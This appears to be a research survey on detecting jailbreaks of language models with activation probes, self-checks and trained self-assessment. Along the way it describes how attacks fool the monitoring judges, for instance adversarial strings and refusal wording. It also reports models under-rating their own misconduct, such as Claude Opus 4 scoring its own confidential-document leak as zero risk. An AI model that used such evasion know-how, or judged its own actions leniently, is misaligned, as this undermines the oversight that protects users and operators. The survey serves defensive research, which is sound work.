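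Anthropic used this combination to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and if the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final logit is a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious breach and no strategy that worked on all eight test questions. The previous system, which had no probe, would have had about 1.7 breaches in that many attempts at its measured breach rate. This difference is too small to show that adding the probe made the system harder to break, but there is no sign that the probe weakened it, and the new system needed far less compute.

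### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

Kramár and colleagues built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was prompt length. The researchers trained most probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens. They compared the probes with Gemini models asked to classify the prompt. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its Gemini products.

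| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Google's selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
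| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.7% |

The last column combines nine kinds of error, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Averaging over a million tokens hides a short harmful request, so the first probe missed nearly all the long attacks. Taking the highest moving average fixes this but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to score high by accident. It also led the second probe to flag 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

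Google's selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and then uses the highest average. Its overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at a tiny fraction of the compute, but it missed twice as many of the attacks another model had rewritten as stories. When Flash classified the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about, the combined error was lower than either model's alone. The margins of error are wide, but the result fits Anthropic's finding that probes and language models make different mistakes.

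In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, which makes an open model called Beam, addressed the labelling problem more directly. They had a language model divide long conversations into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and label each chunk separately. Their probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, and they trained it on about a million labelled chunks with a version of the softmax-weighted loss.

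Probes located harm much better when trained on chunk labels than on one label per conversation. Performance was measured with an AUC restricted to false-positive rates below 10% and rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. In matched tests on users' requests, probes scored 0.90 with chunk labels and 0.64 with whole-conversation labels. Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.95.

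With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the Reflection AI probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large model that the researchers prompted with their policy. This gap overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%) and its test labels came from the same process as its training labels. Measured by whole conversations, the two were almost level, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. The probe is mainly better at finding where the harm occurs, which matters to an operator who wants to stop one step of a long task and let the rest continue.

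### What a probe needs

Only someone who runs the target model can use a probe. A business that uses a model through another company's service receives text, not activations, so it has to use a separate classifier or a self-check unless the provider runs a probe for it.

Each probe also works with only one model. Its weights apply to particular activations, which mean different things in another model, so a developer has to train a new probe for every release. Developers can reuse the labelled examples, since Alfano and colleagues ran recorded conversations, including some that other models had produced, through Beam. Developers also have to retrain the probe when their policy changes.

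A monitor may not need activations from the original conversation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the original activations, while others used activations from the same model run on an altered copy of the conversation, for instance one with a new system prompt. The original activations gave an AUC at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative. The monitors were more elaborate than linear probes, and the task was not jailbreak detection. Still, the result suggests that a probe's main advantage is that a capable model has already processed the text, and that the original activations add only a little information about what the model is going to do.

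### Reading the activations at an added token

The activations at the last token of an answer serve mainly to predict the next token, and may not indicate whether the answer was harmful. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a special "gist" token after the answer and trains the token's embedding together with a small classifier. The target model processes this one extra token using its KV cache, and the classifier uses the resulting activations to decide whether a jailbreak has succeeded. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the check takes about a thousandth of the time needed to generate the answer.

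Their system then fine-tunes the target model to refuse the prompts it has flagged. The fine-tuning changes only layers after the middle layer that the detector reads, so it doesn't alter the activations the detector depends on. Yu and colleagues report that attack success fell to nearly zero after about ten detections, a result that reflects the retrained model's refusals as well as the detector. A false alarm can train the model to refuse a harmless request, so they mix ordinary questions and answers into the training to limit this.

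The added text can also be a question in plain words. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried a probe that reads the activations at the last token of a suffix asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information. It performed about as well as their moving-average probe but took more compute. OpenAI's interpretability team had better results with a similar method in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). The team found that combining a question to the model with a probe on its activations worked better than using either alone, and needed few training examples.

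## Asking the model whether the text is harmful

In a self-check, the system asks the target model, or another copy of it, whether the text is harmful and uses the reply as the verdict. This requires no probe, labelled examples or access to activations. It also achieves safety-capability parity automatically, because the judge can read anything the target model can. However, a model that has just answered a jailbreak may not classify the same material correctly.

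### Putting the question before or after the text

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested one of the simplest versions in *LLM Self Defense*. After the target model finishes an answer, their system pastes it into a template with instructions to classify the text as harmful or not harmful, then sends the result to a fresh instance of a model. That instance never receives the user's prompt.

The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. To get the harmful answers, they altered requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and for Llama 2 they selected the plainly harmful answers by hand. Each model then judged whether its own answers and the other model's were harmful, with the question placed either before or after the answer.

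| Judge | Answers from | Detection rate, question first | Detection rate, question last | False-positive rate, question first | False-positive rate, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 98% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Moving the question from before the answer to after it hardly changed the detection rate but greatly reduced Llama 2's false alarms. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged even an explanation of how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues attribute the difference to priming. When the question comes first, the model processes the whole answer after reading a question about harm, rather than as ordinary text. The model can use the whole text for its verdict in both cases, so missing information can't explain the difference.

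The fall in false alarms from 42% to 9% is too large to be luck, even with only 50 harmless answers. However, GPT-3.5 had no false alarms to reduce, so the evidence for putting the question last comes from one weak model. The high detection rates come from an easy test, since much of the harmful text was chosen because it was obviously harmful. Even with the question last, Llama 2 flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers, which would make it useless as a filter.

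### Showing the judge the prompt, the answer or both

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the three options. It used an attack in which an automated search finds a meaningless-looking string that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. Vicuna 7B, a small open model, answered 95 of 100 harmful requests with this string attached. The table shows how many still got through when another model, or Vicuna itself, acted as judge.

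| Judge | Prompt only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 7% | 7% |

Llama Guard 2, Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama 3 for classifying harmful text, let through 21% when given both the prompt and the answer, while ordinary Llama 3 let through 1%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the classifier worse at judging unnatural-looking text.

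Checking only the prompt seems to work perfectly, but three of the four judges may have been reacting to the attack string rather than to the harmful request. The judges flagged at most 2% of ordinary harmless requests. When the researchers attached the attack string to harmless requests, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged all of them and GPT-4 flagged 68%. Detecting the string is enough to stop this attack, because innocent users don't add such strings, but it doesn't show that the judges would detect harm in a jailbreak written in ordinary language.

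The higher figures for checking answers may also be misleading. Brown and colleagues counted any reply to a harmful request as harmful unless it contained typical refusal wording. A rambling reply with no dangerous content would therefore count as a successful attack, and a judge that correctly let it pass would appear to have missed an attack.

Checking only the answer keeps the attacker's words away from the judge. But the judge can then miss answers written in substitute terms, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Anthropic's older output classifier. Showing both the prompt and the answer fixes this but exposes the judge to the attack again.

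### Asking in the same conversation or a fresh one

An operator can reuse the KV cache by adding the harmfulness question to the end of the existing conversation, but the model then judges an answer that the conversation attributes to it.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured how the ratings of ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, change when the work they are rating is presented as their own. They studied code and the actions of AI agents, not replies to jailbreaks. In one experiment, a model wrote fixes for software faults and rated how likely each was to be correct. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to see which fixes worked. When the fix appeared in a fresh conversation as the user's, the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in a follow-up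 question, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The ratings rose most for the faulty fixes.

The effect on safety judgements could be larger. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. In a simulated office email system, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

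Explicitly telling the judge that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied authorship, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the text. With code from another model, the AUC was 0.99 in every layout. A developer who tests a self-check on a ready-made set of harmful answers could therefore miss the bias.

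Jailbroken answers might not produce the same bias, but there is no obvious reason they wouldn't. The simplest precaution is to copy the text into a fresh conversation, as Phute and colleagues did, though this gives up the computation saved by reusing the KV cache. The bias should matter less when the model checks only the prompt, because the user wrote the prompt and the model is not judging its own answer.

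### Wording the question and reading the reply

Chen and colleagues give "Is it harmful?" as the typical question, which leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked several general-purpose models a similarly simple question in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. GPT-4 flagged every plainly worded request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 30% of the harmful requests in a category called "expert advice". DeepSeek V3 flagged 3% of those. These models could surely understand the requests, so they probably defined harm differently from the researchers. An operator can include a particular policy in the question, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, but a longer question takes more computation.

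A one-word reply is the simplest to read, but Llama 2 sometimes ignored the required format, and Phute and colleagues had to sort the replies by hand. A one-word reply also gives the operator no threshold to adjust. In tests by Mariaccia and colleagues, six general-purpose models flagged between 0.7% and 11.5% of harmless prompts. An operator who considered a model's rate too high could only reword the question or change the model.

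Reading the probability of each possible reply solves this problem, as it does for Llama Guard. If the question asks for "yes" or "no", the operator can compute a harm score

*s* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.6, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other tokens. The most likely reply is "no", but the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or about 0.33. An operator can flag everything above 0.25 to catch more jailbreaks, or flag only text that scores above 0.9 to reduce false alarms.

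*SafeLLM* (2025) describes a system that combines such a score with a separate classifier. It offers the model two options, "(A) Harmless" and "(B) Harmful", and takes the probability of B as the self-check's score. The combined score is

*f* = *α* · *P*(classifier) + (1 − *α*) · *P*(B)

where *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the classifier counts. If *α* is 0.5, a classifier score of 0.2 and a self-check score of 0.8 average to 0.5. Combining the two helps only if they tend to make different mistakes, as with probes and classifiers.

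A third option is to have the model write a short analysis before its verdict. This takes longer, but the analysis can identify what a disguised request is really for.

### Looking for the harmful part while the answer is written

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this kind of analysis helps. The system sends each prompt to two instances of a model at once. One answers as usual while the other checks the prompt for harmful content. The system holds back the answer until the second instance replies "No", meaning it has found no problem. If the second instance finds a harmful part, the user receives a refusal that quotes it. Running the two instances in parallel keeps the delay short for most users.

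The question has two versions. In the direct version, the model must copy out any part of the prompt that might violate its safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak, or reply "No" if there is none. In the intent version, which includes two worked examples, the model must summarize what the user really wants in one sentence and then judge that summary.

They tried both on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ten kinds of jailbreak. The table gives simple averages over the ten. The first column of figures is the share of attacks that the target model did not refuse, the second is the share that the check missed, and the third is the share that got past both the model and the check.

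| Model and question | Not refused | Missed by the check | Got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 65% | 88% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, intent | 65% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-4, direct | 32% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4, intent | 32% | 15% | 9% |

The direct question was nearly useless on GPT-3.5, which missed more attacks when asked to judge them than when it simply had to refuse them. Asking for the intent first cut its misses by almost two-thirds. With GPT-4, the direct question worked better. Wang and colleagues explain that the direct question relies on the model's ability to tell harmful text from harmless, which only GPT-4 could do well enough, while the intent question supplies some of the missing reasoning.

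Another possible reason is that the direct question also asks whether the user intends a jailbreak. GPT-4 could flag a prompt for its suspicious form even when the harmful request was well hidden, whereas a summary of the user's intent would leave out the form. The direct question also blocked slightly more ordinary prompts, which fits this explanation. GPT-4's answer rate on 805 ordinary prompts fell from 97.3% to 94.6% with the direct question and to 97.0% with the intent question.

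Two kinds of attack were exceptions to the general pattern. GPT-3.5 failed to refuse 78% of prompts that split a harmful request into separate pieces, but it failed to detect 86% of them, even when asked for their intent. Both models were also worse at detecting harmful prompts in Bengali than at refusing them. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 8% of the Bengali prompts but missed 14% with the direct question and 30% with the intent question.

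All of these models are now obsolete. In 2026 Waibl and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as a judge of harmful prompts in nine categories of disguise and manipulation. It flagged 89% to 97% of the prompts in eight categories, including encoded prompts. In the ninth, labelled ASCII, it flagged 12%, and two smaller OpenAI models did slightly worse.

Missing a disguised prompt matters only if the target model can understand it. If GPT-5.2 could not read the ASCII disguises, it probably could not have answered them either, and letting them through would do no harm. It would be more worrying if the model decoded such text when asked to act on it but not when asked to judge it. Detection rates alone don't show which of these happened.

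### Why a model might recognise what it did not refuse

The argument for self-checks is that a jailbreak steers what the model writes, and judging a text is a different task from answering it. If the jailbreak doesn't also steer the judgement, the model can catch an attack that it failed to refuse.

Wei and colleagues' attack made a refusal unlikely by telling the model to begin its reply with a cheerful opening. When the same prompt appears in quotation marks, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether it is harmful, the reply doesn't begin with that opening, and nothing makes "yes" an unlikely continuation. Self-checks may also help with encoded prompts, because a model that never learned to refuse requests in Base64 can still evaluate what they mean if prompted to.

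Several studies have found the gap that this argument predicts. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), which introduces a defence called SAGE, found that most of the open models it tested recognised many more harmful prompts than they responded to safely. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had classed as harmful when asked separately, and that Mistral Large answered more than half. In *SDGO* (2025), Qwen2.5 72B identified 100% of the harmful requests but defended against only 21%.

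A detection rate of 100% is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because a judge that calls everything harmful would also achieve it. A model could also recognise more prompts as harmful than it refuses simply because it applies a stricter standard when asked about harm than when asked for help. The gap between recognition and refusal is therefore evidence that a model's judgments of harm can differ from how it responds, but the size of the gap overstates how much a self-check would help at an acceptable false-positive rate.

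The SAGE study also examined the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention weights indicate how much each token contributes. For each jailbreak, the researchers took the 15 tokens with the most weight and counted how many belonged to the original harmful request rather than the text wrapped around it. The count was higher when the model was judging the prompt than when it was answering it. This supports the idea that the two tasks differ, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines a model's output.

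More direct evidence comes from changing a model's activations. In 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reported that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different activation patterns. The researchers found the harmfulness pattern at the last token of the user's request and the refusal pattern at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but the activations at the end of the formatting tokens resembled those for accepted harmless requests.

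They then added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. These replies distinguish the two patterns, because a model that had only become more inclined to refuse would answer "No", which here means that the prompt is harmless. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern on a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal pattern generally left it at "No". The answer therefore depends on the harmfulness pattern, so a self-check should still work after an attack that weakens only the refusal pattern.

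Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the distinction through jailbreaks that ask the model to play a part. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. For each layer, they calculated the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless requests, first with the requests alone, which gives **r**, and then inside the role-play, which gives **δ**. They measured how much of the original difference survived as

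*ρ* = (**δ** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

A value of 1 means that the role-play leaves the original distinction at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remains along the original direction. The distinction stayed strong at the request's tokens but weakened at the formatting tokens where the answer begins. Where role-play overcame some refusals but not others, the distinction was weaker in the cases where it succeeded. Adding the lost difference back to the activations restored refusals, so the weakening was a cause of the model's failure to refuse.

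This result is encouraging for self-checks that place the question after the request, because the model can draw on the request's tokens, where the distinction is still strong. However, Chowdhury and colleagues did not test self-checks, and they studied role-play in a few relatively small open models.

Some jailbreaks also appear to weaken the harmfulness pattern itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that it stayed strong for only some types of jailbreak. *HARC* (2026) confirms that the harmfulness and refusal patterns are separable, but finds that attacks suppress both before the model begins its answer. A self-check that depends on a weakened pattern could fail along with the refusal.

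### When the jailbreak also affects the judge

Wang and colleagues' results show how often the model fails to refuse a prompt and the direct check also misses it. In one kind of attack, a trained program searches for wording that works on the target. GPT-4 failed to refuse 29 of 100 such prompts. The direct check caught all 29, so the wording that worked on GPT-4 did not work on the judge, even though the judge was given the full text of each attack.

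The result was different when another language model had repeatedly rewritten each request in natural language. GPT-4 did not refuse 33 of the 100 prompts, and the check missed 10 of those 33 but only one of the other 67. If the two failures had been independent, only about four prompts would have got past both.

The most natural explanation is that a convincing enough disguise works both when the model answers a request and when it judges whether the request is harmful. If a request is presented as legitimate research, the model may help because it takes the purpose to be legitimate, and it will then make the same mistake when asked about harm. But the rewriting may also have removed the harm from some requests. Wang and colleagues counted any reply without refusal wording as a successful attack, so a harmless answer to a request that the rewriting had made harmless would count as a failure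 of both the model and the check.

An attacker can also write text aimed at the judge. Brown and colleagues searched for strings that would work on both the target model and the judge. The judge did worst when Llama 2 checked only the prompt, flagging none of the attacks. But because the same string had to work on both models, the success rate against the target fell from 95% to 27%. When GPT-4 judged both the prompt and the answer, 10% of attacks succeeded. Every combination they tried did better than having no check, although attackers with better methods may be able to fool the judge without losing as much effectiveness against the target.

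Hiding the prompt from the judge doesn't fully prevent this, because an attacker may get the target model to repeat the planted text in its answer. Ordinary phrases in an answer can also mislead a judge. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that refusal wording at the start of a harmful answer could change a trained classifier's verdict to harmless. In many of these cases the classifier did not label the answer as a refusal, so it had not mistaken it for one. The classifiers in that study were trained for the task, but a self-check that reads the answer is exposed to the same wording.

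Answers in code are also difficult to judge. GPT-5.2's results suggest that a capable judge can often read a standard encoding, but it cannot read a private code without the prompt. A harmful answer can also be a computer program whose stored text contains the dangerous information. The judge then has everything it needs, but it has to consider what that text would tell a reader as well as what the program does when it runs.

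Giving the judge the prompt, however, exposes it to anything the attacker wrote in it, so no choice of input protects a self-check against every kind of attack. An operator has to decide which weakness is worse for the service, or run two checks with different inputs and accept the extra computation.

### Asking before the model answers

If models recognise more harmful requests than they refuse, a developer can try to make them use that judgement before they reply. SAGE prompts the model to analyse the request for harmful elements and to follow a protocol for responding if it finds any. The same instance then produces both the judgement and the answer, and the judgement is already in the text when the answer begins.

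*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested a similar setup, in which the task is harmless but the user supplies harmful material for it. When the researchers told models to do a safety check first, harmful responses fell below 5% for several of them, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model then acted on its own verdict in more than 93% of cases, refusing the task if it had flagged the material and carrying it out if it hadn't.

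This agreement is compatible with the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large often answered prompts they had classed as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues asked for the classification in a separate conversation, so it could not influence the answer. Together, the two results suggest that models often fail to refuse because nothing has led them to assess whether the prompt is harmful, and that they usually act on an assessment once they have written it down.

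A check made before the answer also avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues found, because the model has not yet written an answer that could bias its judgement. But it can't catch harm that becomes apparent only in the answer, and the attacker's text is still in the model's context when it makes its judgement. Writing the analysis also delays every request, including harmless ones. *SDGO* describes how to avoid this delay by using the model's own judgements as a training signal, so that the model learns to refuse what it would have flagged.

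## Training a model to assess its own conversations

An ordinary self-check relies on the model following an instruction that nobody trained it to follow. It may ignore the required format, as Llama 2 sometimes did, or apply a different definition of harm from the operator's. A developer who controls the model can train it to give verdicts, much as they would train an auxiliary classifier, while still using it to answer users.

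### A tag after every answer

In *SELF-GUARD*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models to end every answer with the tag "[harmful]" or "[harmless]". A filter of fewer than ten lines of code reads the tag before the user receives anything. It passes on harmless answers with the tag removed and replaces harmful ones with a fixed refusal.

The training had two stages. The first taught the model what counts as harmful, using existing collections of toxic and non-toxic text. A language model wrote a reason for each label, and the model in training learned to give the reason before the conclusion. The second stage taught the model to add tags, using harmless questions and answers from a public dataset and harmful ones written by GPT-3.5. Models trained without the second stage never added a tag, even when told to. Omitting the first stage made the defence less reliable on two of the three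 models tested. On Vicuna 1.5, a small open model, the attack success rate was 18.9% without the first stage and 7.2% with it.

The researchers tested the system on 200 harmful questions, each asked plainly and with nine kinds of jailbreak. They also measured how often the models refused 200 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

| Model | Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
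|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.1 | None | 61.1% | 6.5% |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Vicuna 1.1 | SELF-GUARD | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | None | 57.8% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | SELF-GUARD | 7.2% | 8.0% |

SELF-GUARD did much worse on a second test, which covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. On Vicuna 1.1, attack success was below 9% for subjects such as malware, fraud and hate, but between 78% and 87% for legal, financial and health advice, which was higher than with no defence. The model had learned to answer everything and tag what was harmful, and such advice isn't harmful in the ordinary sense. Adding training examples for each subject reduced average attack success across all 13 from 38% to 9%. A model's general understanding of harm therefore doesn't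 cover everything an operator may want to forbid, but further training can teach it to recognise those subjects.

Wang and colleagues also had the trained Vicuna 1.1 check answers from GPT-3.5, which they couldn't train. On the plainly harmful subjects, this cut attack success by 43 percentage points, compared with 47 points when Vicuna checked its own answers. The best existing filter they tried on GPT-3.5 cut it by only 8 points. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the training, since the model judged another model's answers almost as well as its own.

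All these models are obsolete, but any self-check shares SELF-GUARD's weakness of depending entirely on the tag being right for safety. The researchers acknowledged that some prompt could always induce a false "harmless" tag. They suggested replacing the tags with secret codes, so that an attacker couldn't search for text that makes the "harmless" tag more likely. The codes worked as well as plain tags against the nine jailbreaks, but none of those jailbreaks targeted the tag.

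### Anthropic's self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described a system of this kind that it had been using since June. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, cite SELF-GUARD among the work they built on. After each of Claude's answers, their system adds a short instruction to the conversation, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude replies with a compact verdict that has five parts:

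- whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, for instance something that Anthropic's usage policy forbids
- the type of harm
- a priority score, which tells human reviewers how urgent the case is
- whether Claude turned the request down
- a one-sentence reason for the verdict

This assessment is more useful to a reviewer than a tag. A request for help attacking a hospital's computers and a request for an insulting limerick may both break the policy, but the priority score can put the hospital request at the top of the queue. Recording refusals separately also lets the company distinguish failed attempts from those that obtained help.

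The system appends its question to the existing conversation, so it can reuse the KV cache and needs little extra computation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted to act as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations. Both figures are at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Copying a stronger model's verdicts

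*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the training, which also had two stages. In the first, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the full set of safety rules to write example assessments, and Claude learned to reproduce them. Claude therefore doesn't need to be given the rules for each assessment, which is why the added instruction can be so short.

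SELF-GUARD and Anthropic's system differ in which words the model learns to produce. Both use the standard penalty for predicting text,

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*(*i*) | everything before *y*(*i*))

where *y*(*i*) is the *i*-th token of the text being learned. In SELF-GUARD's second stage, the sum covers both the answer and the tag. The model therefore practises writing harmful answers as well as labelling them, and if the tag is wrong, nothing else stops the answer. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic counted only the tokens of the assessment. The user's request and Claude's answer were there for Claude to read, but it got no practice in producing them, so it could learn from conversations full of harmful material without becoming more likely to write any.

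The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training strengthens those that score well. The score had six parts: whether the format was valid, whether the harmful-or-not verdict, the category and the subcategory were each right, whether Claude had correctly reported a refusal, and how close its priority score was to the teacher's.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude had only memorised the kinds of harm it was shown. It removed every example of one kind, such as cyberattacks or financial fraud, from the training data and then tested Claude on that kind. 凤凰网 reports that detection hardly fell, and that recall for fraud stayed at 80% to over 90%.

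This is good evidence that the training mainly teaches Claude to report what it already recognises. The assessment training didn't include fraud, but Claude had seen it many times in pretraining and in learning what to refuse. The result is weaker evidence about rules that a model couldn't guess, like the ban on financial advice that SELF-GUARD missed. An operator would probably still need examples for those.

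### Detection rises with model size

Anthropic ran the same kind of test on four models of different sizes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest detected about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest 96%, according to 凤凰网. Random flagging would detect 1%, so even the smallest model did better than chance, but it missed most harmful conversations.

The 96% is higher than the 78% for Fable 5, so the two tests probably used different conversations or a different standard of harm. The comparison between the four sizes is more informative than either number alone. It fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 missed most jailbreaks when asked about them directly, while GPT-4 caught nearly all. It also supports a version of safety-capability parity in which judging harm takes considerable ability.

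Zhang and colleagues present the method's main advantage as the fact that a model's self-assessment improves along with the model. A company that guards its model with a small separate classifier has to improve the classifier whenever the model improves. However, self-assessment would do little for someone running a small model, who might do better with a purpose-built classifier such as the smallest Qwen3Guard.

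Part of the rise may also be due to how detection was measured. If a strong model supplies the labels treated as correct, a larger student will tend to match them more often, including where they are wrong.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Fable 5's recall, or detection rate, of 78% is the share of conversations judged harmful by a stronger model that Fable 5 also flagged. Its recall on conversations that are actually harmful may be different, but people can't read enough of the millions of conversations to identify those, so using the stronger model's verdicts as the reference is a reasonable substitute.

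Suppose that 1,000 conversations in a large sample are truly harmful, and the reference classifier flags 800 of them along with 100 harmless ones. A self-assessment with 78% recall, measured against those 900 flags, catches 702 of them. If the 702 include all 100 harmless conversations, and the self-assessment catches none of the 200 harmful ones that the reference missed, it has found 602 harmful conversations. If the 702 include no harmless conversations, and it catches all 200, it has found 902. The true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 90% with the same reported recall.

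The figure leaves out any jailbreak that both models miss. They are likely to miss some of the same ones, especially if the reference resembles the teacher that the self-assessment learned from. In that case, recall partly measures how well the student copied the teacher. The test also records a false positive when the self-assessment flags real misuse that the reference missed, so some of the 1% may be correct.

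Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The 78% figure is sound evidence that self-assessment can do most of the work of a classifier that needs more compute, but it is much weaker evidence about how many jailbreaks go unnoticed.

The figure also appears to combine requests that Claude refused with requests that it answered. The refused requests should be easier to flag, because Claude has already detected a problem. If Claude had refused 70% of the harmful requests and flagged 95% of those, it would need to flag only 38% of the requests it answered to reach 78% overall. The answered requests are the successful jailbreaks, so recall on those alone would better measure how well the method detects them.

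### Reviewing accounts instead of blocking answers

Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way of blocking attacks, with poor results. 凤凰网 reports that the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, which means about a third of the otherwise successful attacks were stopped. The explanation given is that attackers learn immediately from a block that they were detected, and can rephrase until they get through. Most people who misuse a chatbot are probably not trying to deceive a judge, which would explain why the same method found 94% of high-priority cases in one test but did badly in this one.

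Claude also assesses the conversation only after it has finished its answer, which is too late to block that answer unless the operator holds every answer back until the assessment is done.

Anthropic uses Claude's verdicts on its own conversations for review. Users see neither the instruction added to request a verdict nor Claude's reply, and neither becomes part of the later conversation. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team.

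Grouping flags by account can be considerably more accurate than relying on any single verdict, which makes a 1% false-positive rate much more tolerable. Suppose reviewers look at any account with at least three flags in a day. If an innocent customer has 20 conversations that day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in 1,000. A customer with five harmful conversations, each flagged with 78% probability, would reach three flags about 93% of the time.

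The calculation underestimates the risk to innocent customers whose work looks suspicious every day. A security researcher who is wrongly flagged one day will probably be flagged the next for the same reason. Anthropic can add a note to the assessment instruction saying that the customer is authorised to look for vulnerabilities in a particular open-source program. According to 凤凰网, Claude then stops flagging work on that program but continues to flag attacks on anything else.

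Zhang and colleagues report that the system revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is the strongest evidence that it is useful. 凤凰网 describes a single business customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the system's flags led to a group that was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate scams that win victims' trust before taking their money. These cases involved repeated misuse, which review by account is best at finding. Someone who needs only one harmful answer would be much harder to catch this way.

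### Whether a persuaded model can report itself

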